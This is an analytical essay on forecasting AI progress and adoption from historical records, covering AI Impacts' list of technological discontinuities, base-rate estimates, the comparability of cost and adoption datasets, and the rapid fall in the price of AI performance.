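Grace's summary of the project, the usual source for its results, reports ten events that caused large, robust jumps and five that caused moderate, robust ones. The number of trends is 37 in the summary's opening but 38 in its closing section and on the project's main page.

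Other figures from the project are higher because they count different things. A trend is one measure followed over time, and an event is a particular invention or achievement. A discontinuity is the jump that one event caused in one trend, so an event that caused jumps in several trends counts several times.

| | All jumps of at least 10 years | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
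| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one (of 38) | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of the 14 large, robust discontinuities because the project tracked structure height in several overlapping ways. An earlier version of the main page listed 68 discontinuities in total, so older references to the project may give that number.

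The next table lists the ten events. The fourth column shows each jump recalculated from the project's data, assuming the earlier trend was exponential.

| Event | Measure | Reported jump (years) | Jump on an exponential trend (years) | New record divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,510 | 8,510 | 4.8 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 | about 400 | 5–6 |
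| First transatlantic cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | 203 | 32 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | 12 | 78 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | 60 | 2.5 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | 101 | 4.1 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | 132 | 54 | 1.9 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 | about 7,000 | 2,400 |
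| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing with a weapon | about 500 | 28 | 35 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 | 34 | 2.7 |

Only five of the ten stay above a century if all the trends are exponential, and the 1919 flight only just does. All ten remain above ten years, so we can be fairly confident that they were jumps, but their size is much less certain. Straight lines may be right for some of these trends, but a forecaster comparing them with AI, where people usually describe progress in percentages, should use the exponential figures.

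Grace's five moderate events are the warship HMS *Warrior* (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 jet (1956), pellets shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper (2009).

The other 48 events are much weaker evidence. Columbus's second voyage counts as a jump of 1,465 years because it averaged 5.8 knots, compared with 3.3 on the first, and the only other crossing in the data is from around the year 999. The Washington Monument counts as a jump of 106 years because it was nine metres taller than a cathedral finished 573 years earlier. The 88 discontinuities are also concentrated in a few fields: the heights of structures and the sizes of ships account for 46 of them.

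Even the robust cases depend on a researcher's judgement and on data from online sources that nobody checked thoroughly. The trend before the Pyramid of Djoser, for instance, has three data points over 6,000 years. Grace expects many details to be wrong but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three robust events.

### Years of progress favour slow fields

AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, which makes it possible to compare bridges with explosives but also makes jumps much easier to find in slow fields. The George Washington Bridge less than doubled the previous record, yet it is on the same list as nuclear weapons, which were 2,400 times as powerful as earlier explosives of the same weight.

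In MIT's data, batteries improved at an exponential rate of 7.0% a year, so a battery that suddenly doubled the record would be ten years ahead of the trend. Processors improved at 36.3% a year, so a ten-year jump would require a 38-fold improvement. A hundred-year jump would require an improvement of about 1,100-fold in batteries and nearly six quadrillion-fold in processors. A technology that improves as fast as processors is therefore unlikely ever to produce a large discontinuity by this definition.

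The same problem arises with AI. Suppose the computing power used to train the largest AI model grows tenfold each year. A company that suddenly used 10,000 times as much as the previous record would be only four years ahead of the trend. This jump would be extraordinary, but the project would not record it.

The two AI trends that AI Impacts examined are weak evidence that AI progress is smooth. Neither contained a jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 were so regular that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, was also a few years ahead, but the trend before it covered only two years of competition results.

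The choice of curve for the earlier trend can remove jumps as well as shrink them. The Royal Navy's largest ships grew roughly along a hyperbola, a curve that speeds up until it reaches infinity at a finite date. Their sizes show eleven jumps in one measure and eight in another when compared with the usual straight lines and exponentials. Using a hyperbola removes all of these, and it shrinks the jump from the *Great Eastern* from about 400 years to between 11 and 13. Although the hyperbola fitted past sizes best, it predicted later ones very poorly. It implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, but by many measures nobody built a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern* for another forty years.

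### Why the frequencies are not base rates

Large, robust jumps appeared in 32% of the trends and accounted for an average of 14% of all the progress in a trend. The average trend had one such jump per thousand years. These figures don't measure the chance that a new technology will produce such a jump.

The frequencies of discontinuities in AI Impacts' record can't serve as base rates because the researchers went looking for jumps. They gathered around ninety suggestions through Facebook, Quora, and a bounty for good examples, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. When they described the method, they had yet to fully investigate around fifty of the suggestions. AI Impacts warns that the sample is probably "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities, and treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

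The bound is loose partly because some trends cover only part of a technology's history. The message-speed data, for example, omit the years from 1493 to 1841. The yearly rate also depends on how the trends are combined. Pooling all the years in the data gives a rate of only about 0.02% a year, even counting jumps of every size, largely because the altitude record begins around 350,000 BC.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate a base rate that avoids this selection. Sempere had already answered the project's call for cases with *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, which looked for jumps in much the same way. The new estimate used 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors had no reason to favour sudden progress. The list ranged from nuclear technology to condoms and roller coasters.

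Sempere read about each of the 50 technologies, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had made a jump at some point, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50, or 24%, seemed to have made a big jump. Sempere assumed that about a third of these would pass AI Impacts' test for large, robust jumps. This leaves 4 of the 50, or 8%, which Sempere rounded to 10%.

To estimate when a jump might come, Sempere measured how long the technologies with big jumps had waited for the first one. The average was 1,055 years from the first mention of the technology. Leaving out printing and starting no earlier than 1750 cut this to 88 years, or about a 1% chance per year. Combining the two estimates gives:

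10% chance of ever making a jump × 1% a year = 0.1% a year

This equals AI Impacts' average rate, but partly by coincidence, because Sempere's figure would be ten times lower with the 1,055-year average.

The assumption that a third of the big jumps would pass has some support. AI Impacts had investigated seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had made a big jump, and found large, robust jumps in three. Using three-sevenths instead of a third raises the estimate from 8% to about 10%, but seven cases are too few to distinguish between the two fractions.

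Sempere's sample has other weaknesses. The list includes whole fields, such as robotics, alongside single products, and a broad field has more opportunities to produce a jump. Sempere also did not tie the judgements to a measure. Petroleum, for example, counts as a big jump because people began using far more of it after about 1850. This shows rapid adoption of a better fuel, which can happen even if the ability to heat or light a home improves gradually. Sempere accepted the loss of precision to include jumps for which good data are missing or ambiguous. One example is the fall in book prices after the printing press, which AI Impacts examined but did not count as a robust jump.

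Sempere raised both figures for AI, to a 30% chance that it is a technology that makes large, robust jumps and, if it is, a 2% chance of a jump each year. Together these imply about a 5.5% chance over ten years, up from about 1% without the adjustment. Sempere called the adjustment unprincipled and likely to change with more thought. The 1% estimate is at least based on a sample, but most of the increase to 5.5% comes from Sempere's impression of AI.

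### Which measures matter

People who disagree about whether AI will progress suddenly often agree on the historical facts but disagree about which records are relevant. One argument for smooth progress is that jumps are more likely where few people are trying to improve the thing measured. When thousands of engineers compete to improve a product, someone will usually find the easy improvements early, which leaves less room for a rival to make a sudden large gain. AI attracts a huge number of people and a great deal of money, so its most closely watched measures should improve gradually.

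Several of the ten events fit this argument. The *Great Eastern* seems to have existed mainly because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought such a ship was a good idea. It never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. Grace suggests that Germany could have built something like the Paris Gun earlier but had no reason to, since the gun was inaccurate, carried a small payload and served mainly to frighten Parisians. Building height is an even clearer example of a record that depends more on ambition than on ability. Nobody built anything taller than the tallest pyramid for nearly four thousand years, but that is weak evidence of what builders were able to do.

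The project's totals also support the argument. Its researchers separated measures of performance at an activity's main purpose from features, which are desirable but secondary.

| Type of measure | Trends | Jumps per trend | Large jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features, such as ship size | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Product performance, such as cotton ginned per worker | 6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
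| Other | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The difference between features and performance is striking, but it rests on less evidence than the table suggests. All 73 jumps in product features come from just five fields (structures, ships, Atlantic crossings, bridges and altitude), and there are only six trends in product performance.

Nuclear weapons are the main counterexample. Armies cared a great deal about explosives, and the Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars to develop the bomb. Explosive power jumped anyway, because fission releases far more energy than any chemical reaction and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material to start. Competition had improved chemical explosives only slowly, and it could not produce a series of bombs with power between that of chemical and nuclear weapons.

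Defenders of smooth progress can reply that effort also jumped. A forecaster who knew the Manhattan Project's budget would have been less surprised by its result, and could watch for a similar surge of spending in AI. Early nuclear weapons also may not have been a cheaper way to cause explosions, so the jump may not appear in a measure of cost. The increase in effort helps to explain the jump, but a measure of cost would have left out much of the bomb's importance, because a single aircraft could now destroy a city.

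A wider objection is that, once the outcome is known, someone can nearly always find a measure that rose smoothly. A curve that a few specialists could have drawn at the time does little for the governments and companies that the technology surprised. It is just as easy to invent a measure that contains a jump. The project excluded such measures, and gives the example of weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street around the time her household discovered a cheap supplier.

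The same disagreement arises in AI. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had about ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) as the largest language model announced a few months earlier, which could be a break in the trend for model size. But its error in predicting text fell roughly as expected from smaller models, so there was no break by that measure. Neither measure shows whether the model's ability to write code or to reason jumped. Forecasters can avoid this disagreement by specifying in advance which measure they will use and how large a jump would count as a discontinuity.

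The deepest disagreement is about whether records of bridges and ships are relevant to AI at all. Someone in 1800 who learned that a future bomb would rely on unknown physics would have gained little from the history of gunpowder. If human-level AI requires a similarly new principle, its effects will depend on how that principle works, and base rates from other technologies will be little help. If it comes from enlarging and refining existing systems, past rates of progress are a better guide. Those who favour base rates argue that forecasters should still start from them and revise their estimates as they learn more about the technology. This is reasonable, as long as forecasters do revise their estimates when there is evidence of a new mechanism.

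### What a list of events can add to a forecast

A list of events has no values for the years in between, so a forecaster cannot average it like a set of adoption curves. Even with complete histories, averaging would shrink the jumps. Suppose donor A improves tenfold in its fifth year, donor B improves tenfold in its fifteenth, and neither changes otherwise. Averaging the two equally on a logarithmic scale gives two jumps of about threefold, which matches neither history.

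Averaging the sizes of the jumps is no better. The ten large, robust events have a mean reported size of about 2,000 years but a median of about 450, because the pyramid and nuclear weapons account for most of the mean.

The list is more useful for adding a separate scenario to a forecast, in which AI breaks from the trend. The composite gives the path AI would follow if past trends continued, and the record of jumps helps estimate the chance and size of a break. Cost forecasts based on a random walk already allow for ordinary shocks, so the scenario should cover only larger ones.

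The size of a discontinuity transfers to AI better as a multiple of the previous record than as years of progress. The median event in the list raised the previous record about fivefold. At the rate batteries improve, a fivefold jump equals 23 years of progress. At the rate for processors, it equals 4.4 years, which is too few to qualify as a discontinuity in the project's list. Forecasters therefore can't use the 0.1% yearly rate as the chance of a fivefold jump in AI. To estimate that chance, they have to return to the project's trends and count every fivefold jump, including those in fast-moving fields.

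A jump may also change the rate of progress afterwards. Grace found sharp changes in the growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest temperature of superconduction rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBa₂Cu₃O₇, jumped by 58 degrees with that material, and then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. At the new rate, ten years of progress would add nearly as much as the jump did. Grace describes the link between discontinuities and changes in growth rate as a quick observation that needs checking. Stagnation can also follow a jump, as the long gaps after the pyramids and the *Great Eastern* show. A forecast of AI that includes a jump should therefore consider both a faster and a slower rate afterwards.

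Some jumps are also predictable. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed could not affect the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The record then reflected sixteen years of progress at once. A ballistic missile can cross an ocean only if it travels at several thousand knots, so the first to do so was certain to be far faster than any aircraft of the time. Anyone following the range of rockets could have predicted this jump.

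Forecasters can look for similar thresholds in AI. Suppose a company will let an AI system handle insurance claims without supervision only if it makes errors on fewer than one claim in a thousand. The error rate might fall steadily for years while the share of claims handled unsupervised stays at zero, then jumps when the system meets the standard. A composite built only from that share would give no warning of the jump, but the trend in errors would give some.

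## Whether units can be compared across the datasets

Researchers have converted most of the historical records into common units, such as years or percent per year, to show different technologies side by side. The table shows what each dataset counts and its unit after conversion.

| Dataset | What it counts | Unit after conversion | Technologies | Period | Coverage | Includes AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
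| CHAT | Equipment, output or users | Logarithm of use per person, or usage lag in years | 104 | Early 1800s to 2003 | 161 countries | No |
| Adoption lags | Amount in use, or people within range of a network | Years from invention to estimated arrival | 31 | Inventions from 1779 to 2009 | 139 countries | No |
| HATCH | Market share, production, capacity or units | Steepness, or growth duration in years | 130 | Launches from 1743 to 2011 | 228 countries | No |
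| US household series | Mostly shares of households or adults | Percentage | 45 lines, some repeated | 1860 to 2019 | United States | No, but separate surveys cover it |
| Performance Curve Database | Cost of one unit | Percentage fall per year | 66 | 1929 to 2013 | Mixed, often one country | No |
| MIT, measured rates | Record performance | Improvement rate k | 30 | Mostly ends by 2009 | No country breakdown | No |
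| MIT, patent estimates | Citations between patents | Estimated k | 1,757 | Patents from 1976 to 2015 | US patents | In a follow-up study |
| AI Impacts | Record values | Jump in years of earlier progress | 38 trends | Prehistory to 2018 | Worldwide records | Chess and image recognition |

A forecaster may want to compare two technologies within one dataset or follow one technology across datasets. A composite also requires the datasets to agree on which technologies were fast, because otherwise the choice of dataset determines the forecast.

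### Two technologies in one dataset

In the cost data, yearly percentage changes are comparable between technologies but levels are not. Our World in Data plots each of the 66 series in a different unit chosen for display, so the relative heights of the lines are meaningless.

Cost figures for technologies that make the same product can cover different things. Farmer and Lafond compare coal, whose cost has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no trend, with nuclear electricity, which has become two or three times as expensive, and solar panels, which have become far cheaper. But the coal figure covers only the fuel, the nuclear figure covers electricity from a complete plant, and the solar figure covers the panel without installation, the cost of which has not fallen as fast. The trends are informative, but they don't show which source of electricity was cheapest.

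In HATCH, comparing technologies is harder than comparing countries because some of its measures are stocks, such as installed capacity, and others are flows, such as annual production. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, show how much this matters. They were replying to Benjamin Sovacool, who had collected ten examples of rapid energy transitions. One was Brazil's switch to cars that can run on ethanol as well as petrol:

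| Measure of the switch in Brazil | Share |
|---|---|
| New cars sold, 2009 | 90% |
| Registered cars, 2010 | 40% |
| Road transport energy supplied by domestic ethanol | 18% |

The transition was nearly complete by one measure and had barely begun by another. Similarly, catalytic converters reached all new American cars in under a year, but took about ten years to reach 80% of the cars on the road. A flow can sometimes stand in for a stock, and Grubler and colleagues accept annual coal use as a reasonable proxy for the stock of coal-burning equipment. For AI, a forecaster should avoid comparing the share of newly sold software that includes AI, which measures a flow, with the share of households that owned a washing machine, which measures a stock.

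Grubler and colleagues also object to Sovacool's endpoints. He measured the time to reach a 25% market share, while the historical studies he compared his cases with used 50%. They correct for this by doubling his durations, which gives 6 to 32 years, compared with 47 to 69 years for older transitions in western Europe. Doubling is too much if his durations start at a 1% share, as they suggest. On a logistic curve with steepness k, going from 1% to 25% takes 3.50/k years and going from 1% to 50% takes 4.60/k, so the right factor is 1.3. Doubling would be correct if the durations started at 10%. The objection to mixing endpoints still holds, and HATCH avoids the problem by calculating every duration from a fitted curve with the same limits.

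The series in HATCH still differ in where and when countries adopted each technology. Across 13 energy technologies, Grubler and colleagues report that growth took longest in the countries that adopted first and became shorter in each later group. Late adopters can buy a product that others have already improved, but they often use less of it. Car ownership per person in Japan in the 1990s was only slightly above the American level of the 1930s. A technology with records mainly from late adopters will therefore appear to have grown faster than one recorded only in the United States. Since HATCH has American data for 120 of its 130 technologies, a forecaster can reduce this problem by comparing American series with each other.

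Comparisons also depend on the scale of what is measured. American railways replaced steam locomotives in 12 years, measured from 10% to 90%, but the rail network took 54 years to grow and the country's whole transport infrastructure took 80. The Soviet figures are 13 years, 37 to 44 years, and 80 years. These few examples can't prove that complexity causes slow growth, though Greene and colleagues found the same tendency across 112 technologies. Replacing one chatbot with another is more like replacing locomotives, while reorganising an industry around AI is more like building the rail network.

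### Solar power and computers across the datasets

In Fink and colleagues' sample, countries adopted solar power an average of 56 years after 1954, or around 2010. Solar power is one of the slowest twentieth-century technologies to be adopted by this measure.

Farmer and Lafond put the price of a solar panel at $1,910 per watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. The price therefore fell about 2,330-fold, halving roughly every five years. It has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, which implies about 17% a year before then. The main cost series covers only the period since 1980, so a forecaster who relied on it would miss the faster decline before it.

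The two records are consistent. Solar panels started out so expensive that their price could fall for decades before they supplied much electricity. The unit also affects when a technology appears to arrive. Fink and colleagues measure solar power in terawatt-hours, each a billion kilowatt-hours. Solar cells were first put to practical use on the Vanguard I satellite in 1958, four years after their invention, but a satellite uses far too little electricity to register in national statistics.

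Greene and colleagues report a median steepness of 0.26 for energy supply technologies in HATCH. This is a growth duration of 17 years, much shorter than the median of 27.5 years for all technologies. The category also includes sources as different as nuclear power and biogas, and the middle half of its series have growth durations of 9 to 34 years, so the median is only a rough guide to solar power. A forecaster who needs solar's own steepness can fit the curve to the national series in the *Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH) Dataset*, which also links to code for calculating growth rates.

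Computers are harder to compare because the datasets cover them differently. The adoption lags are for personal computers and average 14 years from 1973. The cost data cover only components, not whole computers. Costs fell by 39% a year for transistors, 36% for memory and 44% for hard disks. HATCH lists home computers and microcomputers separately, which could lead a forecaster to count one technology twice. The median growth duration for digital technologies in HATCH is 17 years, while surveys of computer use at work imply 42 years.

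Cheaper components do not always make computers cheaper, because manufacturers can use them to build more powerful machines at the same price. Even if the price falls, an office still has to train its staff and reorganise its work. The component series are therefore suitable donors for forecasting the cost of computing, but are of little use for forecasting how soon most workers will use AI.

### Whether the measures agree on which technology was faster

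With wind power included, the datasets disagree even on the order of the technologies. The improvement rates in the table are MIT's measured values of k.

| Measure | Solar power | Wind power | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean adoption lag | 56 years | 23 years | 14 years |
| Middle 80% of countries | 39–65 years | 13–33 years | 11–17 years |
| Median growth duration in HATCH category | 17 years | 17 years | 17 years |
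| Yearly fall in cost | 10% | 4% (Danish turbines) | 36–44% (components) |
| Improvement rate k | 9.5% | 9.2% | 33.0% |

Wind power arrived much sooner than solar power by these estimates, but its cost fell less than half as fast. In MIT's data, the two improved at almost the same rate. Computers rank first on lags, costs and performance, but the HATCH medians for digital technologies are level with those for energy supply.

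Much of the difference between the lags for solar and wind power comes from the different starting dates described earlier, but wind still has the shorter lag when both are measured from market introduction.

Adoption lags and growth durations also leave a gap between them. At a steepness of 0.26, a technology takes nine years to go from 1% to 10% of its ceiling, and neither measure includes those years. This early period can be much longer. Grubler and colleagues cite research on 16 energy technologies that took an average of 22 years to go from first regular sales to 2.5% of potential users. A forecaster therefore can't estimate the time from invention to widespread use by adding a lag to a growth duration.

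Donors chosen for a composite on one measure may therefore be poor matches on another. If AI prices are falling quickly, that is a reason to use donors whose costs also fell quickly to forecast AI prices, but it is much weaker evidence that AI will spread as quickly as those donors did.

### What each conversion throws away

Comparing changes in the logarithm of price leaves out whether a technology has become competitive. On a logarithmic scale, a fall in the price of solar panels from $1,910 to $955 per watt is the same size as a fall from $1.64 to $0.82, but only the second could make much difference to a power company. Farmer and Lafond equate the 2013 price with about 17.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, when the agreed price for a planned British nuclear plant was about 14 cents. By this comparison, solar power was only just becoming competitive after a 2,330-fold fall in price. A forecaster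 can keep this information by recording each donor's price relative to its main competitor's, alongside the yearly rate of decline.

**Scaling a curve to its fitted ceiling removes its final size.** A forecaster can't tell from the steepness whether the ceiling is a small market or most of the world's electricity, and the size is hard to restore afterwards. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) finds that standard methods tend to put the ceiling too low, sometimes even when 30% of the curve is visible. Their growth rate estimates are approximately unbiased, so a forecaster can trust an average of donors' growth rates more than an average of their fitted ceilings.

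Wagenvoort's forecast for solar power, which uses regularities from 120 historical growth records, shows how uncertain final size can be. Its median is roughly 80,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2050, with a 90% range of 13,000 to 470,000. The same research finds that growth is usually asymmetric, meaning that the slowdown does not mirror the initial rise. A logistic curve is symmetric, so converting a series to logistic steepness also discards this asymmetry.

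**Lags measure how soon a technology arrived, not how heavily people used it.** Fink and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for income, countries (including the advanced economies) use solar power at an average of 81% of the intensity of advanced economies, compared with 50% for personal computers. Computers spread between countries far sooner than solar power but remained more unevenly used. A composite of lags would make computers look like the more successful technology in both respects.

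**The same improvement equals more years of progress if earlier progress was slower.** A sudden tenfold fall in price would equal about 23 years of earlier progress for solar panels but only 5 for computer memory.

A forecaster can't reverse any of these conversions from the converted figure alone, and needs the original quantities to predict how much electricity or computing AI will use. Steepness or a lag may be enough for a question about timing.

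### Technologies with both a cost and an adoption record

To test whether falling costs predict how quickly a technology spreads, researchers need technologies that appear in both cost and adoption datasets. Sixteen can be matched by name between Farmer and Lafond's cost list and the technologies Greene and colleagues plot from HATCH: aluminium, ammonia, beer, cane sugar, cars, crude oil, ethanol, gas pipelines, geothermal power, milk, nuclear power, onshore wind, solar panels, stoves, synthetic fibres and televisions. A looser match would add a few more, such as nitrogen fertiliser, since the cost list includes urea.

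Fewer than 16 of these cases are useful. Costs did not fall significantly for five of them (cane sugar, crude oil, ethanol, gas pipelines and nuclear power). These five belong in a fair test, but only 11 technologies with falling costs remain, and the figures for two of those (cars and milk) are not in money. Other pairs match poorly because the cost data cover beer only in Japan, wind turbines only in Denmark and only black-and-white televisions, while HATCH follows adoption across many countries or types of product.

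The overlap also contains nothing that became cheaper as quickly as computing. Polyester fibre had the fastest decline, at about 11% a year. The five technologies whose costs fell fastest, DNA sequencing and four kinds of electronic hardware, have no counterpart in HATCH. Applying any relationship estimated from the 16 to AI would require extrapolating far beyond the data.

Only four of the 31 technologies with adoption lags are also in the cost list:

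| Technology | Mean adoption lag (years) | Yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power | 23 | 4% |
| Synthetic fibres | 37 | 10–11% |
| Cars | 39 | 8% (fuel per mile) |
| Solar power | 56 | 10% |

In the table, technologies with faster-falling costs tend to arrive later, but four cases are too few to support a general conclusion, and solar power's early starting date accounts for much of the pattern.

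A better approach is to collect cost and adoption data for the same technology in the same place. Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues, in *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, do this for a range of technologies and regions. They divide each technology's growth into an early formative phase, an accelerating phase and a steady phase, then compare how fast costs fell in each:

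| Change of phase | Series in which the yearly fall in cost sped up | Series in which the fall per doubling of production sped up |
|---|---|---|
| Formative to accelerating | 25 of 51 | 35 of 49 |
| Accelerating to steady | 6 of 19 | 10 of 17 |

Use of a technology can therefore accelerate without its costs falling any faster, as happened in about half of the series. The two columns differ because production takes longer to double as its percentage growth slows, so costs can fall less each year even if they fall more with each doubling. The evidence is weaker than the counts suggest, since some technologies appear in several regions and only two of the 19 series that reached steady growth are global.

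These comparisons concern how fast costs fall, while a buyer deciding whether to adopt a technology cares about its price and what it will earn. Grubler and colleagues describe two older studies, of 12 and 22 industrial innovations, in which growth took from 2 to 52 years. After the researchers adjusted for industry, investment size and expected profitability explained most of the differences. In the smaller study, profitability had to rise 2.3-fold to offset a doubling of the upfront cost.

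This may explain why Greene and colleagues found no link between unit price and speed of adoption for technologies that mainly firms adopt. Their data include the price but not the profit, and an expensive machine can spread quickly if it pays for itself within a year. A forecaster who wanted to match AI with past technologies by cost would need to add the expected return on adoption to each donor's record.

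## What the datasets leave out and how this limits composite forecasts of AI

A forecaster could use old company accounts to add expected profits to the adoption records. Other gaps are harder to fill. Few people kept figures on products that failed, and forecasters can't enlarge the small set of technologies like electricity. How much these gaps matter depends on whether the forecast is about AI's price, its use or its economic effects.

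### Failed technologies

Most of the recorded technologies succeeded, so a composite built from them estimates how fast AI will spread if it succeeds. This distortion is survivorship bias. The expected share of users also depends on the chance of failure:

expected share = p × composite share + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the chance that the technology catches on, and f is the share of potential users who adopt it if it does not. Suppose a composite predicts that 60% of companies will use a new AI product in ten years. If the product has a 50% chance of catching on, and failed products end up in 5% of companies, the expected share is 32.5% (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 5%). We can't estimate p from the datasets, because they leave out the technologies that failed.

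The correction matters a great deal for products that few companies have tried, such as AI systems that do a whole job without supervision, but hardly at all for chatbots, since about 40% of American workers already use generative AI at work.

Leaving out failed technologies also distorts the weights. In a hypothetical set of 20 technologies, ten need new infrastructure. Only two of those ten catch on, and they take 12 years to spread. Of the ten that need no new infrastructure, eight catch on, and they take 10 years. A dataset of only the ten successes would show that technologies needing infrastructure took two years longer to spread, but not that their chance of success was 20% rather than 80%. A forecaster who chose weights from this dataset would treat infrastructure as a minor feature.

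The cost records probably have the same problem. Our World in Data's *costs of 66 different technologies over time* (2025) traces the main collection to personal communications and ten earlier publications, which are unlikely to cover many failed products. AI Impacts' list of jumps overrepresents jumps because its researchers searched for them, but this can't offset the missing failures in a forecast of cost or adoption.

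### Missing early years

The speeds that Greene and colleagues measured exclude the formative phase, in which developers improve a technology and test it in niche markets. By Esposito and Zhang's dates, electricity took fourteen years to go from breakthrough to first usable product, and computers and AI each took about six.

The donors' records often start too late to compare with AI's first years. The US Census Bureau first asked about computers at work in 1984, seven years after the first mass-market machines, when a quarter of workers already used computers. Regular surveys of generative AI at work began five and a half years after GPT-2, and the latest reading is from two years later. Counted from those launches, the two records overlap for only half a year, and many different sets of donor weights would fit such a short period equally well.

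Donors whose records start late can also distort the average. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to donors A and B. Use of A is 38% in year 7 and 40% in year 8, while B's record starts in year 8 at 10%. If the forecaster averages whatever data exist, the composite falls from 38% in year 7 to 25% in year 8, although use of both technologies was probably rising. Keeping only the years that all donors cover avoids this false drop but discards the early years, which a forecaster of AI needs most. Filling the gap with a fitted S-curve keeps those years, but the forecaster has no data to check the estimates against.

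### Few general purpose technologies, and several of them related

Comin and Hobijn list only three general purpose technologies in CHAT. With three donors, a forecaster can choose only two weights freely, because the weights must sum to one. In general, the weighted average can match AI exactly on no more than two features. It may fail to match AI on price, complexity and type of adopter all at once, even if AI falls within the donors' range on each.

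Digital technologies provide more donors, but these depend on one another. At first, most people needed a computer to use the internet, and later many used a mobile phone. All three technologies spread partly because chips became cheaper. If the outcomes of n donors have an average correlation of ρ, an equally weighted average of them is only as precise as an average of this many independent cases:

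effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With an assumed correlation of 0.5, computers, the internet and mobile phones together count as 1.5 independent cases. A hundred donors with the same correlation would count as just under two.

Dependence also inflates forecast accuracy in tests on past data. Forecasting the internet from a pool that contains computers and mobile phones is fairly easy. A harder and more relevant test would remove all the digital technologies at once, then forecast each one from the technologies that remain.

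AI also depends on these donor technologies. Most people could try ChatGPT on a device and connection they already had, while many early internet users first had to buy a computer. None of the datasets records how much existing equipment a new technology can use, so a forecaster would have to collect that data to match on this advantage.

When donors are few, a mixture often has to combine very different ones. Kellogg and colleagues warn that this is safe only if the outcome changes linearly with the features. Greene and colleagues' results suggest that adoption speed does not, because the most expensive technologies spread faster than slightly cheaper ones, even though cheaper technologies generally spread faster. The same is true of material use. A mixture of a very cheap donor and an extremely expensive one could therefore match the price of a mid-priced technology but overestimate how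 fast it spreads.

Blending synthetic control with copying the nearest donors could help, but Kellogg and colleagues choose the blend by repeatedly forecasting later observations from earlier ones. Two years of quarterly surveys on AI at work would provide very little data for this.

### The price of AI

The clearest evidence that AI may be outside the donors' range comes from the research group Epoch AI. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) measures how quickly the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) summarises the results and compares them with earlier technologies.

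The researchers fixed a benchmark score and calculated the lowest cost of reaching it at different dates over three years. They did this for five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. On average the cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell by 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Rougher evidence suggests that the cost has been falling at the overall rate since late 2021.

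In one example, a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science in January 2025, at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. This 725-fold fall is equivalent to at least 80-fold a year, far above the average. This fits another of Roodman and Bye's findings, that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score. They fall 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance before competition drives the price down.

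Roodman and Bye describe AI's price as falling four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, six times faster than that of computing power, 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries and 54 times faster than that of electricity in the century up to 1973. These figures make sense only as ratios of logarithmic rates. AI's price fell 13-fold a year, and the natural logarithm of 13 is 2.56. A quarter of that is 0.64, so the price of DNA sequencing fell about 1.9-fold a year (e^0.64). Dividing 13 by 18 instead would give a 0.72-fold annual decline for batteries, which would mean that they became more expensive.

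A composite cannot match AI's 13-fold annual rate, because a weighted average cannot exceed the rate of its fastest donor. Putting all the weight on DNA sequencing gives a 7-fold fall over three years, compared with about 2,200-fold for AI. Adding MIT's measured improvement rates doesn't raise this limit, because the fastest of them, for optical data transmission, is about the same as DNA sequencing's, at 1.9-fold a year. Only the patent-based estimates for software come close, at up to 9.9-fold a year, and they are uncertain.

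The gap may be overstated for several reasons. The comparison sets a few years of AI prices against much longer records for older technologies, some of which may also have become cheaper quickly at first, as solar panels did. But solar panel prices fell by only about 17% a year early on, compared with 92% for AI, so missing early years are unlikely to explain the whole gap. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objects that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so a subsidy to users may account for part of the fall. Roodman and Bye also call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

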